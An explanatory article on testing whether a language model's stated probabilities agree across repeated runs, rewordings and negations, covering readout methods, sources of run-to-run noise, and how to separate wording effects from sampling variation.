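# Testing whether a language model's probability estimates agree with each other: repeated questions, rewordings and negations

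## What a model's stated probability is, and three tests of it

People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to forecast by asking them for the probability of a future event. The number between 0 and 1 that a model gives in reply is its stated probability. Judging that number usually means waiting to see whether the event happens. Some errors can be found before then, because a model can give two different probabilities for the same event, and they cannot both be right.

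Suppose we ask a model "Will the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate at its next meeting?", meaning the interest rate that the US central bank sets, and it answers 0.62 (all the numbers here are invented). A second run, meaning an independent query in a new session with no record of the first, gives 0.55. The two answers differ by 0.07, although nothing in the world changed between them. In a third session, we ask for the probability that the Federal Reserve will not cut, and the model answers 0.48. The probabilities of a cut and no cut should add up to 1, but 0.62 plus 0.48 is 1.10, and 0.55 plus 0.48 is 1.03, so the third answer is inconsistent with both of the others.

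### How the number comes about

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates the process with the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?". The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. If it draws "David", it appends that to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again, perhaps getting "Fincher". The model produces a written "0.62" in the same way, so another draw could have produced "0.55".

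Temperature is the setting that controls how random the lottery is. If xₖ is the logit of token k and T the temperature, the token's probability is

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" have any real chance, and that the logit for "yes" is higher by 0.5. At T = 1, "yes" then has a probability of 0.62. At T = 0.5 it has 0.73, at T = 2 it has 0.56, and as T shrinks towards 0 the figure goes to 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the likeliest token every time. Temperature is not the only such dial. Top-p sampling, which Keeling and Street also discuss, confines the lottery to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold p, and a low enough p will make almost any model look steady.

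Many models also write a reasoning chain before the final answer. Each token in the chain affects the ones after it, so if one run happens to open with inflation and another with unemployment, the two can end with different probabilities.

### Four ways to read a probability out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for it. Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, call this a direct forecast. The prompt asks how probable the outcome is, and a small parser extracts the number from the reply. The prompt can ask for only the number or let the model reason first, which may affect how much its answers vary. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models assigned numbers to probability words. Asking for an explanation clearly reduced the variance in every model whose answers had varied much without one. That task isn't forecasting,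 so the result is only a hint that explanations would also make forecasts vary less.

The probabilities that language models write tend to be coarse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, to write down probabilities for 960 yes/no questions. It used eight distinct values, and 70.1% of its answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that uses so few values can give exactly the same answer many times and then change it by a large amount.

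A tester with access to the token probabilities can skip the written number. The prompt asks for "yes" or "no", and the readout is

q = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The division, or renormalisation, removes the probability the model gave to other tokens. Li and colleagues took the 100 most likely next tokens, added up the probabilities of those that matched "yes" or "no", ignoring capitals and spaces, and then divided. In the median case, the two answers already had 0.968 of the probability. But when the question took the form "is the label either this or that?", they had less than 0.8 in 29.8% of cases. Sicilia and colleagues did not renormalise, which changed the forecast by less than 1% on average in their fine-tuning experiments on negotiation dialogues.

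Keeling and Street object that some of the tokens left out are meaningful. "Probably" and "perhaps" are reasonable answers to a yes/no question, and there is no obvious rule for combining a 70% chance of the token "yes" with a 12% chance of the token "probably".

The third readout needs only the model's answers. It is the share of yes answers to a repeated yes/no question, so 62 yes answers out of 100 give 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.05 from counting alone. A bigger problem is that the share depends on the sampling settings. At temperature 0 it will normally be 0 or 1, whatever the event. The share can also measure something other than the chance of the event. A model that wrote "0.62" in every run might sensibly answer "yes" in every run too, since a cut is the more likely outcome, and its share would then be 1.

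Since September 2026, some systems sold as "decision models" have returned probabilities directly. According to TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), these models take some content and a set of typed questions and return probabilities, choices or scores instead of prose; examples on the market included Jev from TypeSafe, Decider from Perplexity and Clef from Cloudflare. OpenAI's version became generally available on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). One of its three question types, the "predicate", returns a figure such as 0.9 for the probability that a product has visible damage. This figure is the model's answer, so it counts as a stated probability, just as a written one does.

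A probability that a model produces natively can still be inaccurate. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 exam questions. If the models' probabilities had matched how often their answers were right, no more than about 10% of the answers given a probability of at least 0.90 should have been wrong. The actual error rates for those answers ranged from 1.71% to 12.77%, depending on the model. The format of the question also affects the probability. Li and colleagues asked Jev whether a given label applied to a text, and separately which of three labels applied. The two probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average.

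Anyone who compares models therefore has to hold the readout fixed. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied and whether it did not apply, and added the two probabilities. With token probabilities the sum fell short of 1 by 0.264 on average, while with written numbers it overshot by 0.054. The model and the questions were the same, and the error even changed sign. (The questions concerned the classification of short texts and not future events, so the sizes need not carry over to forecasts.)

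### What the outcome can show

Once the Federal Reserve has met, the forecast can be scored. The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.62 scores 0.38² = 0.144 if the cut comes and 0.62² = 0.384 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

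The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. Sicilia and colleagues prefer scores of this kind to a check of calibration alone, which tests only whether events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives every meeting the long-run frequency of rate cuts would pass that check without helping anyone tell which meetings are more likely to bring a cut.

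The Brier score is poorly suited to detecting small inconsistencies, however. If the true chance of a cut were 0.62, stating 0.55 would worsen the expected score by 0.07² = 0.0049. The score of that forecast changes by 0.10 depending on whether the cut happens, which is about twenty times as much. Detecting such a small inconsistency through Brier scores would therefore take a great many resolved questions, while two queries are enough to observe it directly.

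### The three requirements

Write F(A) for the stated probability of event A, with a subscript for the run where it matters. A′ is the same event in other words. Not-A is the complement, the event that happens exactly when A does not; for a rate cut it covers both an unchanged rate and a rise. The requirements are then:

- F₁(A) = F₂(A), for two runs of the identical question;
- F(A) = F(A′), for two wordings of the same event;
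- F(A) + F(not-A) = 1, for an event and its complement.

If the first equation fails, the model strictly has no single stated probability of a cut, only a spread of possible answers, and each run shows one of them. Exact equality is a demanding standard when sampling is on, and the size of the difference is more informative than whether there is one. The third equation follows from the axioms of probability because exactly one of the two events must happen, so their probabilities add up to 1. A set of probabilities that obeys the axioms is coherent. Anyone who bets at probabilities that break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at those prices that loses money whatever happens. Passing all three tests doesn't prove skill, since a model that answered 0.5 to every question would pass them too.

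The second equation needs more defence, because people also respond to how a question is worded. In probability theory, an event is a set of ways the world might go. "The Federal Reserve cuts its policy rate" and "the US central bank lowers its policy rate" describe the same set. A bet on either sentence would pay out in exactly the same cases, so there is no reason to price them differently. Token probabilities, however, attach to strings of text, and Keeling and Street point out that models can and do give different ones for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". The requirement assumes that the rewording adds no evidence. A version that mentions last week's weak jobs report describes the same event, but the added evidence is a good reason for a different probability.

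Some people call the first requirement idempotency, meaning that asking the same question again returns the same probability. The word's usual senses don't quite fit a forecast. In mathematics, a function is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, f(f(x)) = f(x), as with rounding to a whole number. But a model turns a question into a number, and nobody feeds the number back in as a question. In software, a request is idempotent if sending it again changes nothing further, as with setting a thermostat to 20 degrees twice. By that definition, an ordinary query is already idempotent, even when the answers are 0.62 and then 0.55, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Most papers use plainer terms, such as run-to-run variation or repeatability, which is the word Freyer and colleagues use.

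The term "self-consistency" can also mislead. Consistency is a property of a set of answers, while self-consistency sampling is a method in which a tester draws several reasoning chains for one question and combines their final answers by vote or average. A tester can apply this method to a model even if its forecasts are very inconsistent.

### Whether the number reports a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether the 0.62 reflects a credence, the mental state of being 62% confident. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, that such states plausibly exist, and that the evidence so far does not settle whether they do. Researchers have trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and the probes do better than chance. This shows that the activity carries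 information about truth, but not that the model assigns a degree of confidence to each proposition. Even if it does, the usual ways of measuring that confidence might not track it, because a written number is sampled at random under settings the user chose.

Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish beliefs from other internal states by their purpose. A false belief is defective, but imagining something false is not a defect. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states have no purpose beyond predicting text well, so by this standard they are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Later training in which human raters reward truthful answers can make truth part of their purpose. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. They compare the others to a toaster,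 which cannot be irrational because the standards of rationality do not apply to it.

On that view, a total of 1.10 might be an error in reasoning for one model and only a set of numbers that don't add up to 1 for another. This makes no difference to the tests, because they compare the numbers, and people and programs act on the numbers however the model produced them. Suppose a company's software buys bonds whenever the stated probability of a rate cut is above 0.6. It buys on the first run because the model's answer is above that threshold, but not on the second, because the answer no longer is.

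## Asking the same question again

The owners of the bond-buying software will want to know how much the stated probability of a rate cut varies from run to run. To test this, they can send the identical prompt many times and calculate the standard deviation of the stated probabilities, which is called run noise. Most of the work is keeping everything else the same. The test doesn't measure run noise if the answers change because the vendor replaced the model overnight, or stay the same because a server returned a stored copy of the first reply.

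### How to run the test

The prompt has to be identical to the last character, including the system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's question). The temperature, length limit and amount of reasoning should match those the forecaster will use in practice, because changing them changes the forecaster being tested.

Keeping the model the same across runs is harder than it sounds. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, warn that "gpt-5.4" is an alias and that the vendor can change the version behind it without notice. They report the date their runs began, and they repeated the study with Gemma 4, which they ran on a university's own computers so that its parameters stayed fixed. Testers without such computers can request a dated version, if the vendor offers one, and finish all the runs within a few hours. The host may also change between requests, because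 some pass through a gateway that picks among several hosting companies. In their medical benchmark, Freyer and colleagues fixed the host and switched off automatic fallback to another.

If the forecaster searches the web, the tester can save the documents from one search and paste the same text into every prompt. The tester can then repeat the question with live searches to measure the spread of the whole system's estimates. The difference between the two spreads is the amount that searching adds.

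Every run needs a new session, with any memory feature switched off. Some applications also store a reply and return it whenever the same request arrives again, which is easy to miss and makes the answers perfectly repeatable. The signs are a long reply that matches word for word with sampling on, an almost instant response, or no charge for generated text. Turning the storage off is better than adding a random string, which changes the prompt. A fixed random seed has the same effect as a stored reply. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, avoided a fixed seed with locally run models by computing a separate seed for each call.

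The record of each run should include the full reply as well as the number. Freyer and colleagues also kept the returned model name, the host, the time and the usage. The full reply matters because the program that extracts the number can fail. Jhang's first extraction rule could read only 77% and 58% of the first replies from two small models, while a revised rule could read 100% and 98.9%. Jhang based the revision on the kinds of formatting failure, without looking at the probabilities. Discarding unreadable replies can bias the result, for instance if a model rambles more when its answers are less stable. The tester should therefore decide beforehand when to retry, and should never retry because a number looks odd.

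### Where the variation comes from

With sampling on, the obvious source of variation between repeated answers is the reasoning chain. If two runs share the same reasoning until the last line, they may differ only in whether the model answers 0.60 or 0.62. The answers can differ much more when the reasoning diverges early.

Live searches add further variation. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a program that makes a language model build a forecast in fixed steps. The model first works out a base probability, using a formula where one fits the question. It then converts this to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies the odds by a number for each relevant piece of news. One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The model found an overnight price of $296.71 and estimated the typical daily movement at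 1.53%. From these, a standard formula for share prices gave a base probability of 0.24, and three pieces of news lowered the forecast to 0.19.

Two other forecasting systems that answered the same question used the previous day's closing price, $297.84, which gives a base probability of 0.32 in the formula. A run that relied on a different web page could therefore have started 0.08 higher without any change in its reasoning. Other choices matter less. The figure for daily movement blended an estimate from past prices (1.47%) with one from option prices (1.59%), and using either alone would have given a probability of 0.23 or 0.24. Cao and colleagues found that 91.8% of forecasts on share-price questions of this kind used the same type of formula, but that the model kept choosing different sources for the daily movement.

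The remaining source of variation is rounding, which occurs even at temperature 0 with the documents fixed. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

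Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the change in the order of additions between runs to batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together. The routines that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently for small and large batches, so a question sent at a busy hour can get slightly different logits from one sent at a quiet hour. The number of other users' requests affects the rounding, but nothing in those requests leaks into the answer. The post rejects the common explanation that graphics processors do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on such a processor, gives results that match to the last bit, and the operations a model needs to generate text also keep to a fixed order.

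At temperature 0, such a tiny difference matters only where the two most likely tokens are almost tied. A long text gives many chances for that, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

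LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy for SGLang, another program for serving models. The problem is probably worse for forecasts that involve reasoning than for a bare number. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can lead reasoning models into different chains of reasoning, and that the number and type of graphics processors matter, as does the batch size. People who use a model over the internet usually cannot control any of this, so they should measure the run noise at temperature 0 rather than assume it is zero.

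### What temperature 0 does not fix

Suppose that with sampling on, the model begins by discussing inflation in 60% of runs and answers 0.62, and begins by discussing unemployment in the other 40% and answers 0.50. Its average answer over many runs is about 0.57. At temperature 0, it always begins with inflation and answers 0.62. Apart from rounding effects, the run noise is zero and the model passes the test.

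But the answer is no better than before. It is the one an inflation run would have given anyway. The chain is still one draw from all those the model might have written, and the tester has only arranged to get the same draw each time. The other answer, 0.50, was a sign that the estimate depends on where the reasoning starts. That dependence remains, and a small change to the prompt might reveal it.

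The chain at temperature 0 is also not necessarily the likeliest one, because the software picks the likeliest token at each step rather than the likeliest complete chain. In the example, the inflation opening might lead to a dozen arguments, each with an overall probability of 5%, while the unemployment opening almost always leads to one argument, with an overall probability close to 40%. The likeliest complete chain would then start with the less likely opening.

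A standard deviation means little unless the temperature is reported with it. If a forecaster runs at temperature 0, the test is worth repeating at a higher temperature to see how much the result depends on one particular chain of reasoning.

### Asking again in the same conversation

Asking the question again in the same chat is a different test, because the model's input now includes its first answer. If that answer was 0.62, a second 0.62 may show only that the model can copy. Repetition could also push the model to change its answer. People often repeat a question because they doubt the answer, and a model may treat the repetition as a hint that 0.62 was wrong.

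Either way, the earlier answer is now evidence, so the second number is the probability of a rate cut given that the previous answer was 0.62. The requirement that F₁(A) = F₂(A) does not apply to this case. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) requires equal answers only when the underlying information has not changed between the two questions.

Sometimes researchers want this effect. Graham and colleagues had a model play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company and predict that person's answer to a quarterly survey. Where the same person had answered before, the prompt listed those answers together with the model's own earlier predictions, and it added that "continuity matters". Showing the model its past numbers made sense there, because the aim was to follow one person over time. In a repeat test, it would suppress the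 variation that the test is meant to measure. (When Graham and colleagues tested repeatability, they sent the same prompt in separate calls, so the results of one call were not in the prompt for the next.)

Chatbot developers may reasonably want to measure whether a forecast holds steady when a user asks twice in the same chat. That result should be reported separately from the variation across fresh sessions. If the answers vary widely across fresh sessions but hardly at all within a chat, the model is probably copying its earlier answer.

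### Measuring the spread

Suppose we ask one question in R runs and get the stated probabilities F₁ to F_R, with mean M. The run noise is then estimated by

s = √[ Σ (Fᵣ − M)² / (R − 1) ]

For the five answers 0.62, 0.55, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.57, the mean is 0.60 and s is 0.043. A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of s. If the noise is normal (follows a bell curve), the typical error in s is nearly half the true value with three runs, about a third with five and about a sixth with twenty. The average of s over many questions is much more reliable than the value for any one question.

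With only two runs per question, it is simpler to take the absolute difference between them and average it over questions. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two runs is also normal, with standard deviation √2 × σ. The average size of a normal variable around zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

mean absolute difference = √2 × √(2/π) × σ = (2/√π) × σ ≈ 1.13σ

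A run noise of 0.04 therefore means that two runs differ by about 0.045 on average. The conversion fails when a model uses only a few values. If a model answers 0.95 in nine runs out of ten and 0.05 in the other, its standard deviation is 0.27, but the mean absolute difference between runs is 0.16. This is only 0.6 times the standard deviation, because most pairs of runs agree exactly and a few differ by 0.90.

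Researchers also report how much of the variation in a whole data set comes from repeating the runs. If V_B is the variance of the underlying averages between questions and V_R is the average variance between runs of the same question, the share due to runs is

V_R / (V_B + V_R)

One minus this share is the intraclass correlation. It is a useful measure of how well a single run separates one question from another, but it depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose the run noise is 0.06 on every question. If the questions range from near-impossible to near-certain, and their averages have a standard deviation of 0.30, runs account for about 4% of the variance. If all the questions are close calls and their averages have a standard deviation of only 0.08, runs account for 36%, even though the model is no noisier.

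The share can also hide a few very bad questions. Suppose the noise is 0.02 on 95% of the questions and 0.25 on the remaining 5%. With the wide range of questions, runs again account for about 4% of the variance. Yet for one question in twenty, a single answer is nearly useless. (Splitting the variance further, into parts due to runs, wording and lasting contradiction, needs a larger design.)

### How much the answers vary in practice

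The result closest to real forecasting comes from Cao and colleagues. They ran AuditForecast five times, including its live searches, on each of 50 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The standard deviation per question averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and was below 0.10 for all but two or three of the 50 questions. Even variation this small can affect decisions. If the average stated probability of a rate cut is 0.62 and the standard deviation across runs is 0.04, about three runs in ten will give a probability below 0.6, and in those runs the company's software will not buy.

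AuditForecast also has an advantage because a fixed formula supplies much of its answer on many questions. Cao and colleagues did not run the repeat test on a model that searches and writes down a probability directly, so their figures do not show how steady such a model's answers would be.

Jhang asked models plain questions about everyday scenes. Each prompt gave the caption of a photograph, sometimes with one further sentence of information, and asked how likely a statement about the scene was to be true. For 20 of the captions, Jhang asked every version of the question twice in separate sessions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean absolute difference between the two answers was 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. If the noise is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 8.5, 6.8 and 2.0 points respectively. The models' figures are not directly comparable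 because the two small models ran locally at temperature 0.6, while gpt-6.1-sol ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool, where Jhang could not control its sampling settings.

Noise of this size can be larger than the effect a researcher is looking for. Jhang tested whether a new fact changes the stated probability less when it comes with the words "Someone said that". For Qwen3-8B, the reduction was 2.0 points, about a fifth of the typical difference between two calls with the same prompt. It was detectable only as an average over 240 captions, and Jhang warns against drawing conclusions from single answers from the small models.

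Asking for several estimates in one reply is no substitute for several runs. Jhang also had the models give five weighted estimates in one reply. When the prompt stated a new fact, the estimates within a reply had a standard deviation of 16.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 18.3 for OLMo-2-7B and 7.6 for gpt-6.1-sol, two to four times the run noise. These estimates are not independent, since the earlier ones are in the model's context when it writes each new one. Taking their weighted average did not reliably make the answers more repeatable. The difference between two calls fell from 9.6 to 7.7 points for Qwen3-8B but rose from 7.7 to 9.5 for OLMo-2-7B.

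Graham and colleagues have by far the largest set of questions. For each of 6,075 survey responses by CFOs from 2002 to 2025, they prompted GPT-5.4 to play that person and rate the US economy from 0 to 100. They sent every prompt three times. Differences between survey responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between repeated calls accounted for 4%. The standard deviation over the three calls averaged 2.22 points. The scale measures optimism rather than probability, but the test works in the same way.

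The caution about shares applies to the 96%, reassuring as it looks. The published variances imply a run variance of about 11, or a standard deviation of 3.4 points, well above the average of 2.22. Part of the gap arises because standard deviations calculated from three calls are too low on average. Equal noise on every prompt would give an average of about 3.0, if the calculation divides by R − 1 as above. The rest of the gap suggests that a minority of prompts varied much more than the others.

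The prompts also varied widely, partly because many contained past answers, each from a different person. Within a quarter, the model's scores were on average 90% as spread out as the CFOs' own when the prompt included past answers, but only 26% as spread out for people answering for the first time. The same amount of noise between runs would account for a larger share of the variance among first-time respondents.

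Graham and colleagues also give the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, which came to 4.9%. That measure does not suit probabilities, because the same standard deviation can give very different percentages for an event and its complement. A standard deviation of 0.02 is 40% of a probability of 0.05 but about 2% of 0.95.

Freyer and colleagues ran each of their decision models three times on each medical question. The share of questions on which a model chose the same answer all three times ranged from 92.30% to 100% across models. How repeatable the probabilities were also varied between models. A model's probability can change a lot even when its answer stays the same, for example if it gives option A a probability of 0.95 in one run and 0.70 in the next.

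The opposite can also happen, so Freyer and colleagues measured the change in three ways. Suppose option A gets 0.45 and option B 0.40 in the first run, and the two swap in the second. The probability of the chosen answer is 0.45 both times, which suggests perfect repeatability, but the probability of A, the original choice, has fallen by 0.05. The third measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes over all options, which is also 0.05. For a yes/no forecast, one should always track the probability of the same event, not that of whichever answer was more likely in each run. The study included no repeat runs for ordinary language models, so its results don't show whether decision models are steadier.

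### Why the noise is largest in the middle

Zhu and Griffiths ran an early version of the repeat test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all since superseded. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society. They sent each prompt five times at temperature 1, and the models had to reply with only a number. The variance of the five answers followed an inverted U when plotted against their mean, highest when the mean was near 0.5 and lowest when it was near 0 or 1. Earlier experiments had found the same shape in people.

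A question set with many near-certain events will produce a small average run noise even if the model's estimates are unsteady for events with middling probabilities. Comparisons of noise between models should therefore use the same questions, and it helps to report the noise for events with middling probabilities separately.

To explain the shape, Zhu and Griffiths used the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement. It assumes that a person has some underlying probability θ for an event and estimates it by imagining N cases, in x of which the event happens. The person does not answer x/N, because a small imagined sample can mislead. They combine it with a prior, an initial expectation centred on 0.5, which works as if they had already seen β cases with the event and β without it. The answer is

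F = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

The number x follows a binomial distribution, with mean Nθ and variance Nθ(1 − θ). The mean and variance of the answer are therefore

mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

The factor θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, which produces the inverted U. With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.5 gives answers with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.13. An underlying probability of 0.95 gives a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The mean is below 0.95 because the prior pulls answers towards 0.5. A larger N weakens this pull and reduces the noise. In the experiment, the larger models showed a weaker pull and less noise than the smaller ones.

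The fit is not strong evidence that a language model does anything like imagining cases. Numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), so answers that average close to 0 or 1 cannot vary much, whatever produces them. Zhu and Griffiths also say that a rival account, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits their data in much the same way. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds, because other researchers have argued that training a model to predict the next word leads it to perform something like Bayesian inference.

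The formula also predicts errors in the mean of the answers, which repeating the questions would not remove. The probability axioms require P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) to equal 0. In the Bayesian Sampler, each of the three answers contains the same extra amount on average, β/(N + 2β). Subtracting the third answer cancels only one of the first two extra amounts, so the total should average β/(N + 2β), or 0.08 in the example. Zhu and Griffiths tested eight such identities and found that, in all four models, the totals rose further above 0 the more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones.

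## Rewording the question

Two people at the bond-buying company who ask about the same rate cut in different words should get the same probability. To test this, we need several wordings that describe exactly the same event, and enough runs of each to distinguish the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

### Building a set of paraphrases

A forecasting prompt has up to three parts that a tester can change: the description of the event, the request for a number, and any background information. Rewording the event tests whether the model gives the same probability when the same event is described differently. Rewording the request ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that...") tests how the model turns a judgement into a number. Rearranging the background information, for instance by putting the inflation figures before the jobs report, tests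 whether the position of a piece of evidence affects its weight. Each set of paraphrases should vary only one part, because if several change at once, the tester can't tell which one changed the answer.

The order in which a question lists the evidence should not change the estimate, because each item multiplies the odds by some factor and the product is the same in any order. For example, if the odds of an interest rate cut start at 1 (a probability of 0.5), and the jobs report multiplies them by 1.8 and the inflation figures by 0.9, they end at 1.62 (a probability of 0.62) in either order. Each item should include its date, since the order might otherwise suggest which news is more recent.

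The tester has to define the event precisely before rewording the question. "Its next meeting" will refer to a different meeting in two months, so a better base question is "Will the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate at its December meeting?" The tester also has to say how the question will be resolved. The Federal Reserve sets a target range for the rate, so the answer might count as yes if the upper end of the range is lower after the meeting than before it.

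One valid paraphrase is "Will the US central bank lower its target for the federal funds rate when it meets in December?", since the federal funds rate is the policy rate. But "Will the Federal Reserve have cut its policy rate by the end of December?" changes the event in a way that is easy to miss. If the bank cuts the rate in October and leaves it unchanged in December, the answer to this version is yes, while the answer to the original is no. A model that gives 0.62 for the original and 0.75 for this version may therefore be consistent.

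To find such slips, the tester can list possible outcomes and resolve every version against each of them. The list for this question might include a quarter-point cut in December, a half-point cut, no change, a rise, an October cut with no change in December, and an emergency cut between meetings. Two versions pass if they resolve identically in every case. A second model can look for a case in which one version resolves yes and the other no, and a person can easily verify any it finds. Whoever checks the versions should not see the forecasts, because pairs with large differences would then get more scrutiny than the rest.

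The number of words changed in a question is a poor guide to whether its meaning has changed. Dixon (2026) notes in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that a long paraphrase may preserve the meaning while a single negation reverses it.

Even pairs that researchers write by hand can differ in meaning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) wrote ten pairs of supposedly equivalent forecasting questions. One pair asked whether Nvidia's shares would "close below $100" on any day in 2026 and whether they would "dip under the $100 mark". If the price falls to $99 at noon but recovers before the market closes, only the second answer is yes. Another pair asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" restrictions on postal ballots, but a temporary order can block a rule without striking it down.

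When a model judges whether two texts mean the same thing, its judgements also need to be checked. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to group short answers to factual questions by meaning. Two people and a newer model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed 200 of its judgements. The two people approved 97.5% and 96.5%, and GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%, but only 88.4% were approved by all three. Forecasting questions with deadlines and thresholds are probably harder to compare than short answers.

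### Can the wording itself be evidence?

A question's wording can hint at what the asker knows or believes. Someone who asks whether the Federal Reserve will "finally" cut rates seems to think a cut is overdue, and someone who asks about a war between two countries may have read alarming news. Models may have picked up such associations from text that people wrote, and some of the associations may be accurate. If so, a model that changes its answer when a question is reworded might be responding sensibly to extra evidence.

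This objection has some force, but Bayes' rule limits how much it can excuse. Let w and w′ be two wordings of event A. Any information in the fact that somebody asked about A at all is common to both, so it cancels. What remains is

(odds of A given w) / (odds of A given w′) = [P(w | A) / P(w′ | A)] / [P(w | not-A) / P(w′ | not-A)]

The right-hand side compares how strongly people prefer w to w′ when A is going to happen with how strongly they prefer it when A is not going to happen. If the model gives 0.62 for one wording of the rate-cut question and 0.55 for another, the ratio of the odds is 1.33. That difference is justified only if people's preference for the first wording is about a third stronger when a cut is coming than when one is not.

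Some differences need much more than that. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause "at least 1,000 deaths" before 2027, and it answered 3%. When they asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures", it answered 10%. The odds differ by a factor of 3.6, and it is hard to believe that people favour the phrase "four figures" that much more strongly when such a war is on its way. Two other models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, moved in the opposite direction, from 20% to 10%. If the phrase carried real evidence, one would expect the models to agree at least on its direction. (These are individual answers, so some of each difference may be run noise.)

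A tester can also tell the model, in every prompt, that the wording was chosen at random from several with the same meaning. A model that uses the wording as a hint should then stop doing so, and any remaining spread in its estimates needs another explanation. Wordings with loaded words such as "finally" or "slash" don't belong in the set.

The excuse is even weaker for the bond-buying software, because the program sends the same template every day. The programmer chose the words months ago, so they can't reflect this week's news. If a second program at the company uses a different template and gets a different probability for the same event, the company can lose money. Suppose one program's probability is 3% and the other's is 10%. The company sells a contract that pays $1 if the event happens for $0.03, and buys the same contract for $0.10. The payouts cancel, so it loses $0.07 whether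 or not the event happens.

### Separating the wording from the noise

Suppose we send five wordings of the rate-cut question once each and get 0.62, 0.58, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.61. The standard deviation is 0.035. With a run noise of 0.04, we would expect about as much variation from sending one wording five times, so these answers don't show an effect of wording.

The remedy is to run each wording several times. Let there be K wordings with R runs each, and let M₁ to M_K be the average stated probability for each wording. If V_R is the variance between runs of the same wording and V_W is the variance that the wording causes, then on average

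variance of M₁, ..., M_K = V_W + V_R / R

Averaging over R runs divides the variance of the noise by R but doesn't remove it, so it has to be subtracted:

V_W = (variance of M₁, ..., M_K) − V_R / R

The paraphrase spread is the square root of V_W. If each of the five numbers above were an average over ten runs, noise would contribute 0.04²/10 = 0.00016 to their variance of 0.00125. Subtracting it leaves 0.00109, which gives a paraphrase spread of 0.033 and is good evidence of a wording effect. If each number is a single answer, noise contributes 0.0016, so the subtraction gives a negative result and the numbers are no evidence of a wording effect.

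A negative variance estimate means that noise alone could explain the differences, and the tester can report a spread of zero for that question. When averaging over many questions, however, the tester should keep the negative estimates, because replacing them with zeros would make the average too high. It also helps to alternate between wordings during testing. If one wording is run only in the morning and another only in the evening, a change the vendor makes in between will look like an effect of wording.

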